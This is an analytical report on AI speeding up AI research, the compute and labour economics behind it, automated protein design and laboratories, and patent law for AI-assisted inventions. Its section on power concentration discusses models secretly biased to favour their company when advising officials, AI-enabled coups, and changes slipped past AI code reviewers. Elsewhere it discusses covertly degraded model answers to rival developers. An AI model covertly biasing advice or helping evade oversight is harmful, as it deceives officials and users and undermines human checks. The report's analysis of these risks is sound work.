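AI companies call the process they are working towards recursive self-improvement. It has four steps:

1. A model helps researchers find a better way to train models.
2. With the better method, the same amount of training compute produces a more capable model.
3. The company puts the new model to work on research, where it can do more of the tasks or do them better.
4. Researchers find the next improvement sooner.

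The second step has already made a large difference. Cunningham and colleagues note that better methods cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 model, by a factor of 700 in seven years.

The loop can keep speeding up without more staff or chips only if each round produces a larger gain than the one before. Cunningham and colleagues express this condition as a product of three numbers:

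R × E × M > 1

R is the percentage by which training methods eventually improve if research effort rises by 1%. Cunningham and colleagues take it to be about 1. M is how much a model's capability rises when methods improve, measured in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests. They estimate it at 6.5, so a 1% improvement adds about 0.065 points. E is the increase in research effort from one more point of capability, and it is the hardest of the three to measure. With these values of R and M, the loop sustains its own acceleration if E is at least 1/6.5, meaning that each point makes research at least about 15% more productive.

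Cunningham and colleagues put the recent figure at about 9% per point of capability, by spreading the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported over the 16 points by which Claude models had improved since February 2025. At 9%, one extra point of capability leads to a further 0.56 points, then 0.32, and so on, adding about 1.3 points beyond the first.

The 9% is probably too high as an average, because it relies on people's estimates of their own productivity. But an average doesn't show the trend, and the gains seem to be growing. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute spent on running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. It is unlikely to have allowed that if the models were of little use.

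A loop that dies out can still make research much faster for a while. In an outside assessment, METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace (summarised in Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analysed the tests.

A slower loop also runs through the company's finances. Better models attract customers and investors, whose money buys more chips, which produce better models. A small competitor with equally good ideas has less money for chips.

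### Why experiments need compute

AI can suggest ideas and write the code to test them, but running the tests still takes compute. Tadepalli (2026) points out in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that researchers need compute to find out which of their ideas work, and that compute is only useful if researchers have ideas worth testing.

Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, which was whether a weaker model can reliably supervise the training of a stronger one. It measured how much of the gap they closed between the weak model's performance and that of the strong model when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in a combined 800 hours of work, using about $18,000 of compute. Many universities could afford that, but the method did not work as well on Anthropic's full-size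 models, and a university could not have tested it on them.

Large developers may also gain more from the same discovery. Hans Gundlach and others, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, estimated that better methods cut the compute needed for the main stage of training by a factor of 2.5 a year for the largest models, but only 1.5 a year for small ones. Over three years, those rates cut the compute needed about 16-fold for the largest models and 3.4-fold for small ones. A developer without a large cluster therefore falls further behind even if everyone publishes their methods.

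Researchers disagree about how much a company gains from faster staff if its compute stays the same. Anthropic estimated that doubling the overall pace of progress would take about ten times the roughly fourfold productivity gain it had observed, which implies a gain of around 40-fold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this and offers a guess of about fivefold. METR's later estimate is more consistent with the lower figure, unless Anthropic's staff have become far more productive since the spring or something other than AI caused most of the speed-up.

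Tadepalli suspects that something else did contribute. METR tentatively credited AI with about 80% of Anthropic's speed-up. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become faster has a strong incentive to buy more compute for their experiments. He uses a formula by Ryan Greenblatt in which progress in software is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If AI makes a company's research labour four times as productive, progress is 2.1 times as fast with no extra compute, and four times as fast if the company also buys four times as much compute. After allowing for such purchases, Tadepalli attributes less than half of Anthropic's speed-up to AI itself. METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, but Tadepalli is referring to compute for experiments.

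This is partly a dispute about what counts as a cause. If Anthropic bought the chips because AI had made its researchers faster, AI still caused the whole speed-up, directly or indirectly. The distinction between AI and chips matters in practice to a smaller competitor, which can rent a good model but may be unable to buy four times as many chips.

### Two estimates and what they mean for smaller rivals

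Greenblatt's formula assumes an elasticity of substitution of exactly 1 between labour and compute. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate this elasticity in 2025, using changes in the price of compute relative to salaries at leading AI companies. Their two specifications gave opposite results on whether compute easily replaces researchers. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive.

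One specification counts the raw quantity of compute, while the other counts how many experiments a company could run at the scale of the best current models. Suppose the price of a processor-hour halves while the largest models come to need four times as much compute, so a full-size experiment costs twice as much. Suppose also that companies spend a growing share of their budgets on compute. If the right measure is processor-hours, companies responded to a lower price by buying so much more that their spending rose, which implies an elasticity above 1. If the right measure is full-size experiments, companies spent more on something that was becoming more expensive, presumably because people could not do the work instead, which implies an elasticity below 1.

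Which unit is right depends on how much researchers can learn from small experiments. They can usually tell whether a change makes code run faster by testing it on a few processors. The safety method that Claude's agents found did not carry over as well from small experiments. The true elasticity may therefore differ between kinds of AI research.

The answer matters a great deal to smaller developers. Suppose a rival has as many researchers as the leader but a tenth of the compute for experiments, and AI then multiplies both companies' research labour by ten while their compute stays the same. The table uses the formula from the start of the report, with equal weights for labour and compute.

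| Elasticity of substitution s | Rival's output as a share of the leader's, before | After both get ten times the research labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 43% | 70% |
| 1 | 32% | 32% |
| 0.5 | 18% | 11% |

If labour can easily replace compute, a rival with fewer chips than the leading company can use cheap AI labour to make up for most of the shortage. If it can't, the rival gains almost nothing from the extra labour, because it already had more ideas than it could test. The leader has spare compute, so it can use the extra labour.

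All three rows assume that the rival has AI labour as good as the leader's, but the leader may use an internal model and run more copies of it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes Peter Wildeford's rough figure that AI companies run their models with about 10,000 times as much compute as members of the public do.

A developer can also limit how much its public models help with building other models. Anthropic's short-lived policy allowed it to impose such limits without telling the customer. This is more harmful than a plain refusal, because a customer who is refused can switch to another model, while one who unknowingly gets poor answers may conclude that a good idea doesn't work and give it up.

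### Data that companies have not published

Cunningham and colleagues list the figures that would settle most of these questions. The most important are how quickly training methods are improving inside the companies, how the companies divide their research budgets among people, experiments and running models, and what share of technical advances AI produces. They found no data on how much companies spend on running models for research. OpenAI's daily spending per researcher and Anthropic's September figures on how it allocates compute have since filled part of this gap.

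The best way to measure the elasticity would be for a company to run an experiment that randomly assigns labour and compute to its teams. That would be expensive, so Cunningham and colleagues suggest two cheaper alternatives. A company could vary the amount of AI labour instead of human labour, or it could ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

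The questions to managers would need to use larger increases in the number of researchers to be useful. With equal weights and equal starting quantities, doubling the researchers raises output by 33% if the elasticity is 0.5 and by 46% if it is 2, and no manager can guess precisely enough to tell these apart. With ten times the researchers, output would be 1.8 times as high if the elasticity is 0.5 and 4.3 times as high if it is 2, and a manager might well know which is closer.

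Companies have begun to publish more about their results than about what goes into them. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how well a model has learned to predict text before any further training. Kaplan (2026) responded on December 4 with Anthropic's record, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. These records show outsiders how fast models are improving, but not how much of the improvement came from compute, people or AI.

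### How automation could concentrate power inside a company

Smaller rivals are not the only people who could lose influence. Automation could also leave fewer people with a say inside the leading companies. The argument has four premises:

1. AI becomes able to do most of the research and engineering at a leading developer.
2. The developer lets it, because AI is cheaper and faster than specialists and a company that holds back could lose to its competitors.
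3. Far fewer people then know what the company is doing, so fewer can refuse to take part, object, or tell outsiders.
4. Whoever still directs the company controls systems that governments and businesses depend on.

If all four hold, a few people, or even one, could misuse those systems with nobody able to stop them. For example, a chief executive might want a model to secretly favour the company when it advises officials. Many people now work on each major model, and some of them would have to help or knowingly ignore it. If AI agents did the training and testing, the executive might need only the agents to obey.

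Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar make a similar argument about governments in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). People who seize power have always needed many others to cooperate, including soldiers and officials who could refuse. AI systems loyal to one person could do their work instead.

The more people who know a secret, the more likely it is that one of them will reveal it. If each person has a 5% chance of reporting serious misconduct, and they decide independently, the chance that somebody speaks up is 99% in a project with 100 staff, 40% with ten and 14% with three. But colleagues influence one another, so a large team is a weaker safeguard against misconduct than this suggests. Small teams are also easier to bribe or threaten.

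This can happen without anyone planning it, because replacing expensive staff with cheaper software is an ordinary business decision, and shareholders may insist on it. The danger remains even if a company's leaders are honest, because somebody worse could take over later. A hostile government, for instance, would find it easier to seize a company that could run without its staff.

Some of the premises have stronger evidence than others. AI already does a good deal of the research work, and Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation that Anthropic's research will be almost fully automated by the end of 2027. The extrapolation assumes that the recent trend continues, but the remaining tasks, such as choosing problems, may be the hardest to automate.

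AI companies have not yet replaced their researchers. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that frontier developers doubled or tripled their staff each year from 2023 to 2025. This makes sense if directing a team of agents makes each researcher more valuable. Hiring could still fall once the agents need little direction.

People can also lose sight of what a company is doing while they still work there. Several OpenAI teams have stopped holding office hours because agents now solve most of the problems researchers used to bring to them. One Anthropic employee recalled that small requests for help with a script used to create "a little mutual awareness" between colleagues. Claude is faster, but people no longer need to ask one another. These are anecdotes, but they suggest that staff may know less about each other's work well before anyone loses a job.

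### What could keep power spread out

Competition is the most obvious check, since customers can leave a company they distrust for one with a nearly equal model. But competition only limits each company's power over the others, and doesn't increase the number of people with a say inside each one. It also gives every company a reason to automate quickly. To reduce that pressure, Pachocki has proposed that companies adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measures. Each company would commit not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

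Rivals may also find it harder to keep up as research gets faster. If the leaders progress twice as fast as before, the best open-weight model's 93-day lag would represent as much progress as 186 days did previously. The gap in capability would therefore grow even if the lag in days stayed the same.

Gains that spread to other companies help followers keep up because, as Epoch AI noted, copying a method costs far less than discovering it. But companies try hard to keep their methods secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) lacks most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, because Anthropic removed it to avoid releasing information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Automation may make secrets easier to keep. Researchers take what they have learned with them when they change jobs, and a company whose agents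 run the experiments has fewer researchers with that knowledge for rivals to hire.

Diminishing returns could slow the leaders down. If two steps of a training run each use half of its compute and AI can improve only one of them, cutting that step's compute by 90% reduces the total by 45%. Eliminating the step entirely would reduce the total by only another 5 percentage points. Cunningham and colleagues expect progress to come in short bursts like this, since AI is better at improving some parts of training than others. AI may also get better mainly at tasks that a computer can check, such as programming and mathematics, and more slowly at others.

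Diminishing returns would slow progress and give rivals and governments more time, which is a good reason to doubt that one company will leave all the others behind. But slower progress wouldn't protect researchers' jobs. A company could still end up run by very few people, because it could replace most of its staff with AI that is only as good as they are, even if that AI never got any faster at improving itself.

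AI could also help people with oversight. A company with thousands of agents can have some of them read every change to its code, which no human team could do. Anthropic already uses Claude to review proposed changes. When the company tested Claude on older code, it found that Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on Anthropic's website. Those bugs were accidental, though, and someone who wanted to hide a change would try to get it past Claude.

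Managers can also decide what an AI reviewer examines, who reads its reports, and whether it runs at all. But an employee who sees something wrong can go to a journalist without the company's permission. An AI reviewer would offer similar protection only if somebody outside management, such as the board or a regulator, controlled it and could see the company's internal records.

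## Proteins, drugs and automated laboratories

A biologist has to make a new protein and measure it to find out whether it works, whereas a computer can check a proof and an AI company can test a new training method on chips it already controls. Laboratories, samples and patients may therefore be scarce too, and people who don't train frontier models control access to most of them. Biology also has one of the longest records of outside scientists using a company's AI, because Google DeepMind has offered free predictions from its AlphaFold system since 2021.

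### AlphaFold

A protein is a chain of smaller molecules called amino acids. The chain folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. Biologists can read the order of the amino acids cheaply, but finding the shape by experiment can take months or years. AlphaFold predicts the shape from the order.

DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 on public data. Since 1971, scientists have deposited protein structures in the Protein Data Bank, an open archive that held about 170,000 of them when the model was trained. Public funders had paid for most of the experiments behind those structures, and repeating them would have cost any company far more than training the model.

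In *Do Not Disturb My Circles*, Dubach (2026) reports that the training run used 128 of Google's AI chips for about 11 days and cost under $1 million, but the rental price he quotes gives about $1.1 million. By either estimate, the most expensive training runs of 2026 cost hundreds of times as much. Neither estimate includes salaries or the failed attempts before the final run.

DeepMind first planned a server where scientists would submit one protein at a time. During a meeting, its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, worked out that predicting the structures of all 200 million known proteins would be easier. At ten seconds each, the job would take one machine 63 years, but 1,000 machines could finish it in just over three weeks. DeepMind put the results in a free database. Nobody at Google had to choose which proteins to include, so a biologist studying a neglected parasite had the same access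 to predictions as a drug company.

Dubach writes that more than 3 million scientists use AlphaFold, but the number of users doesn't show what the tool has changed. Hill and Stein's study is better evidence of AlphaFold's effects. It found more basic research on proteins with no previously known structure, but no similar change in early drug development. Besides a protein's shape, a drug company needs to know whether the protein causes the disease and whether a molecule can change the protein's behaviour without doing harm elsewhere in the body.

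DeepMind released AlphaFold 3 on tighter terms in May 2024. It also predicts how proteins fit together with other molecules, including drugs, which makes it more commercially valuable than the earlier version. DeepMind developed it with Isomorphic Labs, a drug company with the same parent. At first, scientists could use it only through a website, for non-commercial work and with a daily limit. After protests, DeepMind published the code that November and offered academics the trained parameters on request. In the same month, researchers at MIT released Boltz-1, an open model of similar accuracy that companies may also use. Wider access therefore came about six months after the original release, a lag similar to that for open-weight language models.

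According to Dubach, Isomorphic Labs has 18 or 19 drug programmes, and its newer system scores 50% on the hardest tests of predicting how drug-like molecules attach to proteins, against 23% for AlphaFold 3. The company keeps the system private, so outsiders can't test whether it does as well on their own problems.

Google also reassigned most of AlphaFold's original authors in the year to July 2026, according to 爱范儿's *AI加速了科学，也在掏空大学* (2026), a Chinese article that draws on the *Financial Times*. Nearly a quarter of the full-time core authors left the company. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, worked for a while on a team improving AI coding and then joined Anthropic. Google replied that its science teams had widened their work without changing direction. Dubach argues that AI for science has always had enough money but too few people free to work on it. AlphaFold's small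 budget fits his argument, though one success is weak evidence of what other projects would need. Scientists who have downloaded AlphaFold's predictions can keep using them regardless of Google's staffing.

### Jones's model of bottlenecks

The economist Benjamin Jones offers a general reason why drug development might respond slowly. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, treats a research project as a set of tasks that all have to be done. Three numbers determine how much AI speeds up the whole:

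- the share of tasks that AI and other machines do,
- how productive the machines are at those tasks,
- the strength of bottlenecks, written θ, which says how far the least productive tasks hold back the rest.

With x as the output of each task, his formula is:

progress = [average of x^θ over all tasks]^(1/θ)

This extends the formula at the start of the report from two inputs to many tasks. Bottlenecks exist when θ is below 0 and get stronger as θ falls. Jones often uses θ = −1, which means an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. Progress is then the harmonic average of the tasks' outputs, in which low values count most. If two equally important tasks each have an output of 1 and AI raises one to 100, the ordinary average is 50.5 but the harmonic average is only 1.98.

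A simple timetable gives the same number. Suppose a project takes 100 days, 50 at a computer and 50 at the laboratory bench. If AI makes the computer work 100 times faster, that part takes half a day, but the bench work still takes 50 days. The whole project then takes 50.5 days, which is about 1.98 times faster. Computer engineers call this limit on the overall speedup Amdahl's law.

| Share of the original time spent at the bench | Computer work 10 times faster | Computer work 100 times faster | Computer work takes no time |
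|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.3 times | 9.2 times | 10 times |
| 50% | 1.8 times | 1.98 times | 2 times |
| 90% | 1.1 times | 1.1 times | 1.1 times |

A better model helps the project in the first row a lot but the one in the last row hardly at all, so owning the best model gives much less of an advantage in fields that depend on long experiments.

A laboratory can do better than the timetable suggests by shifting money between bench work and computer work. Suppose it splits its budget equally between them, with θ = −1, and AI makes the computer half 100 times as productive. Under Jones's formulas, the laboratory should then put about 91% of its budget into bench work. That buys 1.8 times as much bench work as before, while the remaining 9% still buys 18 times as much computer work, and progress is 3.3 times as fast. Better AI can therefore lead a laboratory to spend a larger share of its money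 on experiments. This only helps where more equipment speeds up experiments. Twice as many machines can test twice as many proteins in a week, but a second incubator doesn't make cells grow faster.

Jones also calculates limits on how much AI could speed up research in general. Equipment, buildings and materials make up about a third of research spending in rich countries. If everything in that third became infinitely productive, progress would be 2.25 times as fast. If only half of it did, because things like telescopes and centrifuges stayed as they are, progress would be 1.44 times as fast. AI could speed up progress more by also taking over researchers' tasks. If the whole third were infinitely productive and AI took over a quarter of those tasks, progress would be at most four times as fast. If AI took over 90% of them, the limit would be 225 times.

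These results depend heavily on θ. Jones takes his value from an earlier study of hundreds of fields, which found θ below 0 in all of them and about −1 in the typical field. But that study compared people's contributions to a team, so it may not apply to machines. He also points out that a computer now does in a minute a statistical calculation that would take him a lifetime by hand, but economics has not sped up to match.

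AI could also reduce the number of experiments, which the timetable does not account for. If a better design method triples the share of designs that work, a laboratory needs a third as many tests for the same number of successes. If bench time fell in proportion, the 100-day project would take about 17 days, almost six times faster. In practice, laboratories test proteins in batches, and a batch of 100 may take as long as a batch of 300, in which case a higher success rate would save more money than time.

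### Proteins designed by general models

OpenAI and Anthropic measured such success rates in 2026 by asking their general-purpose models to design small proteins that attach to a chosen target protein. Many medicines work by attaching to a target and blocking it or changing what it does.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published on November 24, reports evidence of binding for all five targets tried. Faisal (2026) writes in *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Can Design Proteins* that the company Onava made and tested 322 designs based on GPT-6.2's work, and that 35 (10.9%) bound. One target accounted for 18 of the 35, and another for only one.

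GPT-6.2 proposed the shapes, a specialised model called SolubleMPNN selected the amino acids, and two others, Boltz-2 and ESMFold2, selected the designs worth testing. Boltz-2 is a successor to MIT's open model. ESMFold2 comes from Biohub, a non-profit research organisation that Priscilla Chan and Mark Zuckerberg started, according to Rosetta Commons' *Biohub releases open source models that utilize evolution* (2026). The company behind GPT-6.2 has some of the world's most expensive models, but it relied on free tools from a university and a non-profit, and on another company's laboratory.

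Anthropic described a larger campaign in *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry*, published in August 2026. Claude produced binders for 14 of 15 targets, and 354 of 1,320 designs bound. Claude chose where on each target the binders should attach, ran publicly available specialised models, and selected 30 designs per target. After the opening instructions, people only approved access requests, kept the computers running and ordered the tests.

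| System that produced the designs | Share of designs that bound |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 with specialised models | 10.9% |
| RFdiffusion, a specialised model, in its original paper | 19% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, all targets in one session | 22.6% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, all targets in one session | 26.7% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, one target per session | 35.1% |
| Biohub's open models | 36–88%, depending on the target |

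The RFdiffusion figure comes from a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), and the last row from *Biohub releases a world model of protein biology*. The comparison is rough because the targets differ, and some are far harder than others. Claude's results ranged from 0% on one target to 90% on another. Still, open models that any laboratory can run appear to do at least as well as the companies' general models. The general models are far behind on AlphaFold's original task, predicting a protein's whole structure from its sequence. OpenAI's best internal model scored 0.38 out of 1, while ESMFold2 scored 0.93.

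General models mainly save experts' time. Anthropic says design work on one target has historically taken a specialist weeks or months, mostly spent running several programs and comparing their output. Claude did it in a day or two. In a design competition for a protein called RBX1, 3.7% of the entries bound to the protein, compared with 40% of Claude's designs for the same target. A laboratory with an interesting target and no design specialist gains the most from this, much as users without programming skills gained from coding agents.

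Many such laboratories could afford this work, and a university group could pay for it from an ordinary grant. When Claude worked on one target at a time, it could use up to 2,500 hours of H100 computing per target. At assumed prices of $3 per chip-hour and $200 to make and test each design, one target would cost up to $7,500 for computing and $6,000 for making and testing 30 designs, plus the charge for using Claude.

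In biology, permission to use an AI model may be harder to get than the money to pay for it. The skills that help design a medicine can also help make a biological weapon, so Anthropic has withheld protein design from general users of Claude Fable 5 and is preparing a programme for approved scientists. OpenAI offers GPT-Rosalind, its life-sciences model, only to qualified customers. An amateur biologist would probably struggle to qualify for either scheme, whereas an amateur with a subscription could solve an Erdős problem without needing anyone's approval.

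People whom the companies turn away can still use open models. Biohub offers its models to researchers everywhere. MIT Jameel Clinic's *Introducing BoltzGen* describes another design model, and several academic and industrial laboratories have tested the binders it produced. These alternatives limit the companies' power to decide who does research. They also mean a company's restrictions only partly protect against misuse.

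None of these proteins is close to being a medicine. OpenAI published no figures on how tightly its designs bind, how well they work or whether they are toxic. Anthropic notes that small binders of this kind are not a standard type of drug, and that finding a strong binder is only the first step towards a drug.

### More ideas than experiments

Scientists who use AI report the bottleneck that Jones's model predicts. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a September 2026 report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, with a survey of 637 scientists. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years to later stages, such as experiments and data collection, and 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown.

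The survey probably overstates how common this is. The researchers recruited scientists through online panels, which may attract frequent AI users, and nearly half of respondents said they used AI intensively. A bottleneck can also move for other reasons, such as a cut in a laboratory's funding. But a growing backlog of untested ideas is what we would expect if ideas have become easier to produce without becoming easier to test.

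Among scientists who save time with AI, 89% spend more than a tenth of that time checking its output, and 46% spend more than a quarter. Someone in the second group who saves eight hours a week keeps fewer than six. Mihai Codreanu, a Google economist and a lead author of the report, says the time spent checking varies a lot between fields, and that proofs are much easier to check than proteins.

AI can speed up some laboratory work, especially reading measurements. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5 the raw files from two instruments that chemists use to identify a compound and measure its purity. The model finished both analyses in under 25 minutes and put the purity at 96.4%, almost exactly the laboratory's own figure. The laboratory's report had arrived four days after the first measurement, but its records show only about two minutes of hands-on work on each spectrum of this kind, so most of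 the four days was probably waiting. A laboratory could cut some of that waiting without AI by reordering its work. The test covered only one routine sample.

### Laboratories that run at night

Robots could remove the bottleneck if they ran experiments as cheaply as AI suggests them. One of the best-known attempts is the A-Lab in Berkeley, California, which makes new materials for uses such as batteries. Sisson (2026), in *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7*, describes how it works at night with nobody there:

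1. Robots mix powdered ingredients in small cups and grind them.
2. An oven bakes the mixture.
3. An X-ray instrument measures what has formed, and other tests show how well battery materials conduct ions.
4. An AI agent interprets the results and proposes the next experiments.

The A-Lab gets through these rounds roughly 100 times as fast as a human researcher. People still decide what it should look for.

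Its breakdowns often have mundane causes, such as a jammed rack, a spilled sample or an ingredient running out. When the robots can't recover, the laboratory alerts a graduate student, who can log in from bed, look through the cameras and try to fix the problem.

An automated laboratory's wrong conclusions are harder to notice than its mechanical faults. In 2023 the A-Lab's researchers reported in *Nature* that it had made dozens of new materials in days. Outside researchers questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims, and the journal later published a correction. Such checks still require experts. If checking took a tenth of a project's original time, a laboratory that did everything else 100 times faster would finish the project only about nine times as fast.

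Robots also can't do most kinds of experiment. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford University, told Hall that laboratories can mainly automate some chemistry, and that work with animals is much harder to automate. He added that existing automated laboratories can be prohibitively expensive. Carnegie Mellon University, for example, announced a $40 million one in 2021. Emerald Cloud Lab, whose customers run experiments remotely on its instruments, was to build it.

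The A-Lab is a public-sector laboratory that the University of California, Berkeley, runs with Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, one of the Department of Energy laboratories that the Genesis Mission serves. The A-Lab uses the national laboratory's supercomputers, so a university that bought the same robots would still lack part of the system.

Outsiders can more easily buy experiments from testing companies. A customer sends a list of protein sequences, and the company makes the proteins and measures whether they bind. Anthropic used two such companies, Twist Bioscience and Adaptyv Bio. *Twist independently evaluated Claude's AI-designed protein binders* reports that Twist tested 1,260 designs in less than three weeks. Adaptyv uses an automated laboratory and runs design competitions that outsiders can enter.

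Testing companies also let outsiders check an AI company's results without access to its model. Anthropic and Adaptyv Bio released the protein sequences and the measurements, so anyone who doubts a result can pay another laboratory to test the same protein. But standard services can't test everything. A biologist who needs to know how a protein behaves in a rare type of tissue still has to find a group that has the tissue.

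### Who gains

Owning a lot of computing power gives little advantage in designing proteins. AlphaFold took a modest amount of compute to train, good specialised models are free, and a day or two of design work costs a few thousand dollars. Larger models could change this if they learned to predict what a protein does inside the body, because a company could then skip many experiments. But most of the measurements needed to train such models don't exist yet.

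Laboratory owners should do better, since Jones's model implies that research money will move towards experiments. How much they profit depends on how easily others can build similar laboratories. Several companies already offer simple binding tests, so competition should keep the price of those tests down. Laboratories that can do unusual experiments have fewer rivals and can charge more, or choose whom to work with.

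Experimental data may give a longer-lasting advantage, because the results of one round can train the model that designs the next. Manifold Bio designed and tested more than 1.1 million small antibodies against 145 targets, over 800 times as many designs as in Anthropic's campaign. The company gave away the AI model that designed them, which makes sense if its ability to test at this scale is worth more than the model. A competitor can download the model in minutes but would have to repeat the measurements to get its own data.

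Public data can weaken this advantage, as the Protein Data Bank did for protein structures. Anthropic's campaign added 354 binders to the public record, almost half as many as the two largest public collections held combined. But drug companies have good reasons to keep their measurements secret, including those from failed designs, because publishing them would save rivals from making the same mistakes. If more of biology's data comes from companies, the next advance like AlphaFold may have to come from the company that has the most of it.

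For drugs, clinical trials probably matter most. Developing a medicine takes 10 to 15 years, and only about one candidate in ten succeeds. Suppose a drug takes 12 years, including four before trials in people begin, and AI cuts those four to one. The drug still takes nine years, and nine candidates in ten still fail. If AI instead helped researchers choose better targets and raised the success rate to one in five, a company would need half as many candidates for each successful drug. Nobody has shown such an improvement yet, and it will take years of trials to find out whether AI can achieve it.

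Cheaper drug design will produce many more candidates than companies can afford to test in people. Small firms already sell promising molecules to large drug companies, much as nineteenth-century inventors sold their patents to manufacturers. AI is likely to increase the number of sellers faster than the number of buyers, so the price of untested molecules should fall. The companies and hospitals that can run trials will then have more influence over which diseases get new drugs. Small firms will need strong patents, because no buyer will pay for years of trials on a molecule that competitors can copy.

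## Patents and contracts for inventions made with AI

A small company that sells a molecule to a drug maker needs a valid patent on it, which requires a human inventor. If a rented model did most of the inventing, the company may have nothing to sell. Its contract with the model's owner also matters, because the owner could ask for a share.

### Only a person can be an inventor

In July 2019, Stephen Thaler applied for two American patents and named his AI system, DABUS, as the only inventor. He said he had not contributed to the ideas, and he filed a document transferring the machine's rights to himself. The Patent Office refused the applications, and the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patent cases, upheld the refusal in *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022). American law defines an inventor as an "individual", which the court took to mean a human being. The court did not decide whether people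 can patent inventions they make with AI's help.

Thaler also argued in Britain that owning DABUS entitled him to patents on what it invented, much as a farmer who owns a cow owns its calf. The UK Supreme Court unanimously rejected this in *Thaler v Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks* (2023), because an invention isn't a physical thing that passes to the machine's owner. An AI company therefore can't patent an invention in Britain merely because its model produced it. South Africa, however, has granted patents that name DABUS as the inventor.

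### What a person must contribute

American courts ask who conceived the invention. Conception means having in mind a "definite and permanent idea of the complete and operative invention". The idea must be clear enough for someone with ordinary skill to carry it out without much further research, so a goal or a research plan is not enough.

The Patent Office first explained how the rules on who counts as an inventor apply to AI in guidance published in the Federal Register (2024). The guidance borrowed the courts' test for joint inventors and required a person to contribute significantly to every claim (each numbered statement of what the patent covers). Giving an AI system a problem was not enough, though writing a prompt to draw out a particular solution might be. Training a system to solve a specific problem could also make someone an inventor, but merely owning the system did not.

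In November 2025 the USPTO replaced this guidance with its *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025), which treats AI as a tool like laboratory equipment, even when it generates ideas. The test for joint inventors now applies only when more than one person is involved. When one person works with AI, examiners ask whether that person conceived the invention, and they normally presume that the applicant has named the right inventors. Rich and Borella (2025) consider this a change of emphasis under a new administration that wants examiners to grant patents more readily under the same case law.

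The new test is harder to pass if read strictly. Someone who supplied half an idea and took the rest from a model has contributed significantly, but may not have conceived the whole. However, if reading and understanding the model's answer counts as conceiving it, almost any user would pass. Courts have held that people who merely appreciate somebody else's invention have not conceived it, but that rule may not apply to a model's answer, because a model is a tool and not another person. No court has yet settled the point, and the guidance doesn't bind judges.

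A Federal Circuit decision in April 2026 made it riskier to name the wrong inventors on a patent. In *Fortress Iron v. Digger Specialties*, a company had two patents on railing panels that didn't name two people at a Chinese contractor who had helped with the design. It found one of them and added him, but nobody could find the other. The court held that a patent with the wrong inventors is invalid if the owner can't correct it, and the company lost both patents.

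Lawyers quickly applied this to AI. Crowell & Moring's *Who Invented That?* (2026) suggests that documents in a lawsuit could show that AI alone had conceived an invention. There would then be no missing person to add as an inventor. The law firm Nixon Peabody, in an alert summarised by 蕃新聞 (2026), warns that a single claim without a human inventor could invalidate the whole patent, including claims that people did invent. If each of a patent's 20 claims has an independent 2% chance of this defect, the chance that at least one has it is 33%.

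Courts haven't accepted that argument yet, and patent owners have some protection. Courts presume a patent is valid, so a challenger needs clear and convincing evidence against it (IPWatchdog, *Correcting the Uncorrectable*, 2026). Poor records can make it just as hard to prove that the named inventor did not conceive the invention. But a buyer can ask for better evidence or offer less. Atamewan argues in *Valuing What the Machine Helped Build* (2026) that valuations should include this risk. If a molecule is worth $100 million with a valid patent and $10 million without one, a 20% chance of losing the patent reduces its value to $82 million.

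### A chemist and a rented model

Suppose a chemist at a small company rents a general-purpose model to help her find a molecule that blocks a certain enzyme. Whether she is the inventor depends on what she did. Courts have not decided such a case, so the answers below are likely outcomes.

| What the chemist did | Is she the inventor? |
|---|---|
| Worked out which part of a known molecule to change and how, then had the model check her design | Almost certainly |
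| Asked for 50 candidates, chose one for chemical reasons she can explain, and altered it | Probably |
| Asked for a molecule, got one, and found by experiment that it works | Unclear |
| The same, but the model also supplied a reliable recipe and correctly predicted the molecule's effects | Probably not |

The third case is unclear because chemistry is unpredictable. Courts accept that sometimes nobody has conceived a compound until somebody successfully makes it, because until then there was no good reason to expect it to work. Under the 2024 guidance, a person who successfully tested an AI system's suggestion might therefore be an inventor. The Patent Office has withdrawn that guidance, but the court decisions behind it still stand.

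This argument gets weaker as models improve. If a model's suggestions nearly always work, the experiment only confirms what a competent chemist would already expect. A chemist who could patent a molecule found this way today might not be able to patent one found the same way in five years.

If the chemist is the inventor, she owns the patent at first, though she has probably agreed to assign her inventions to her employer. The model's developer gets nothing unless a contract provides for it. Its engineers would have a weak claim to be inventors, because they didn't build the model to solve this problem.

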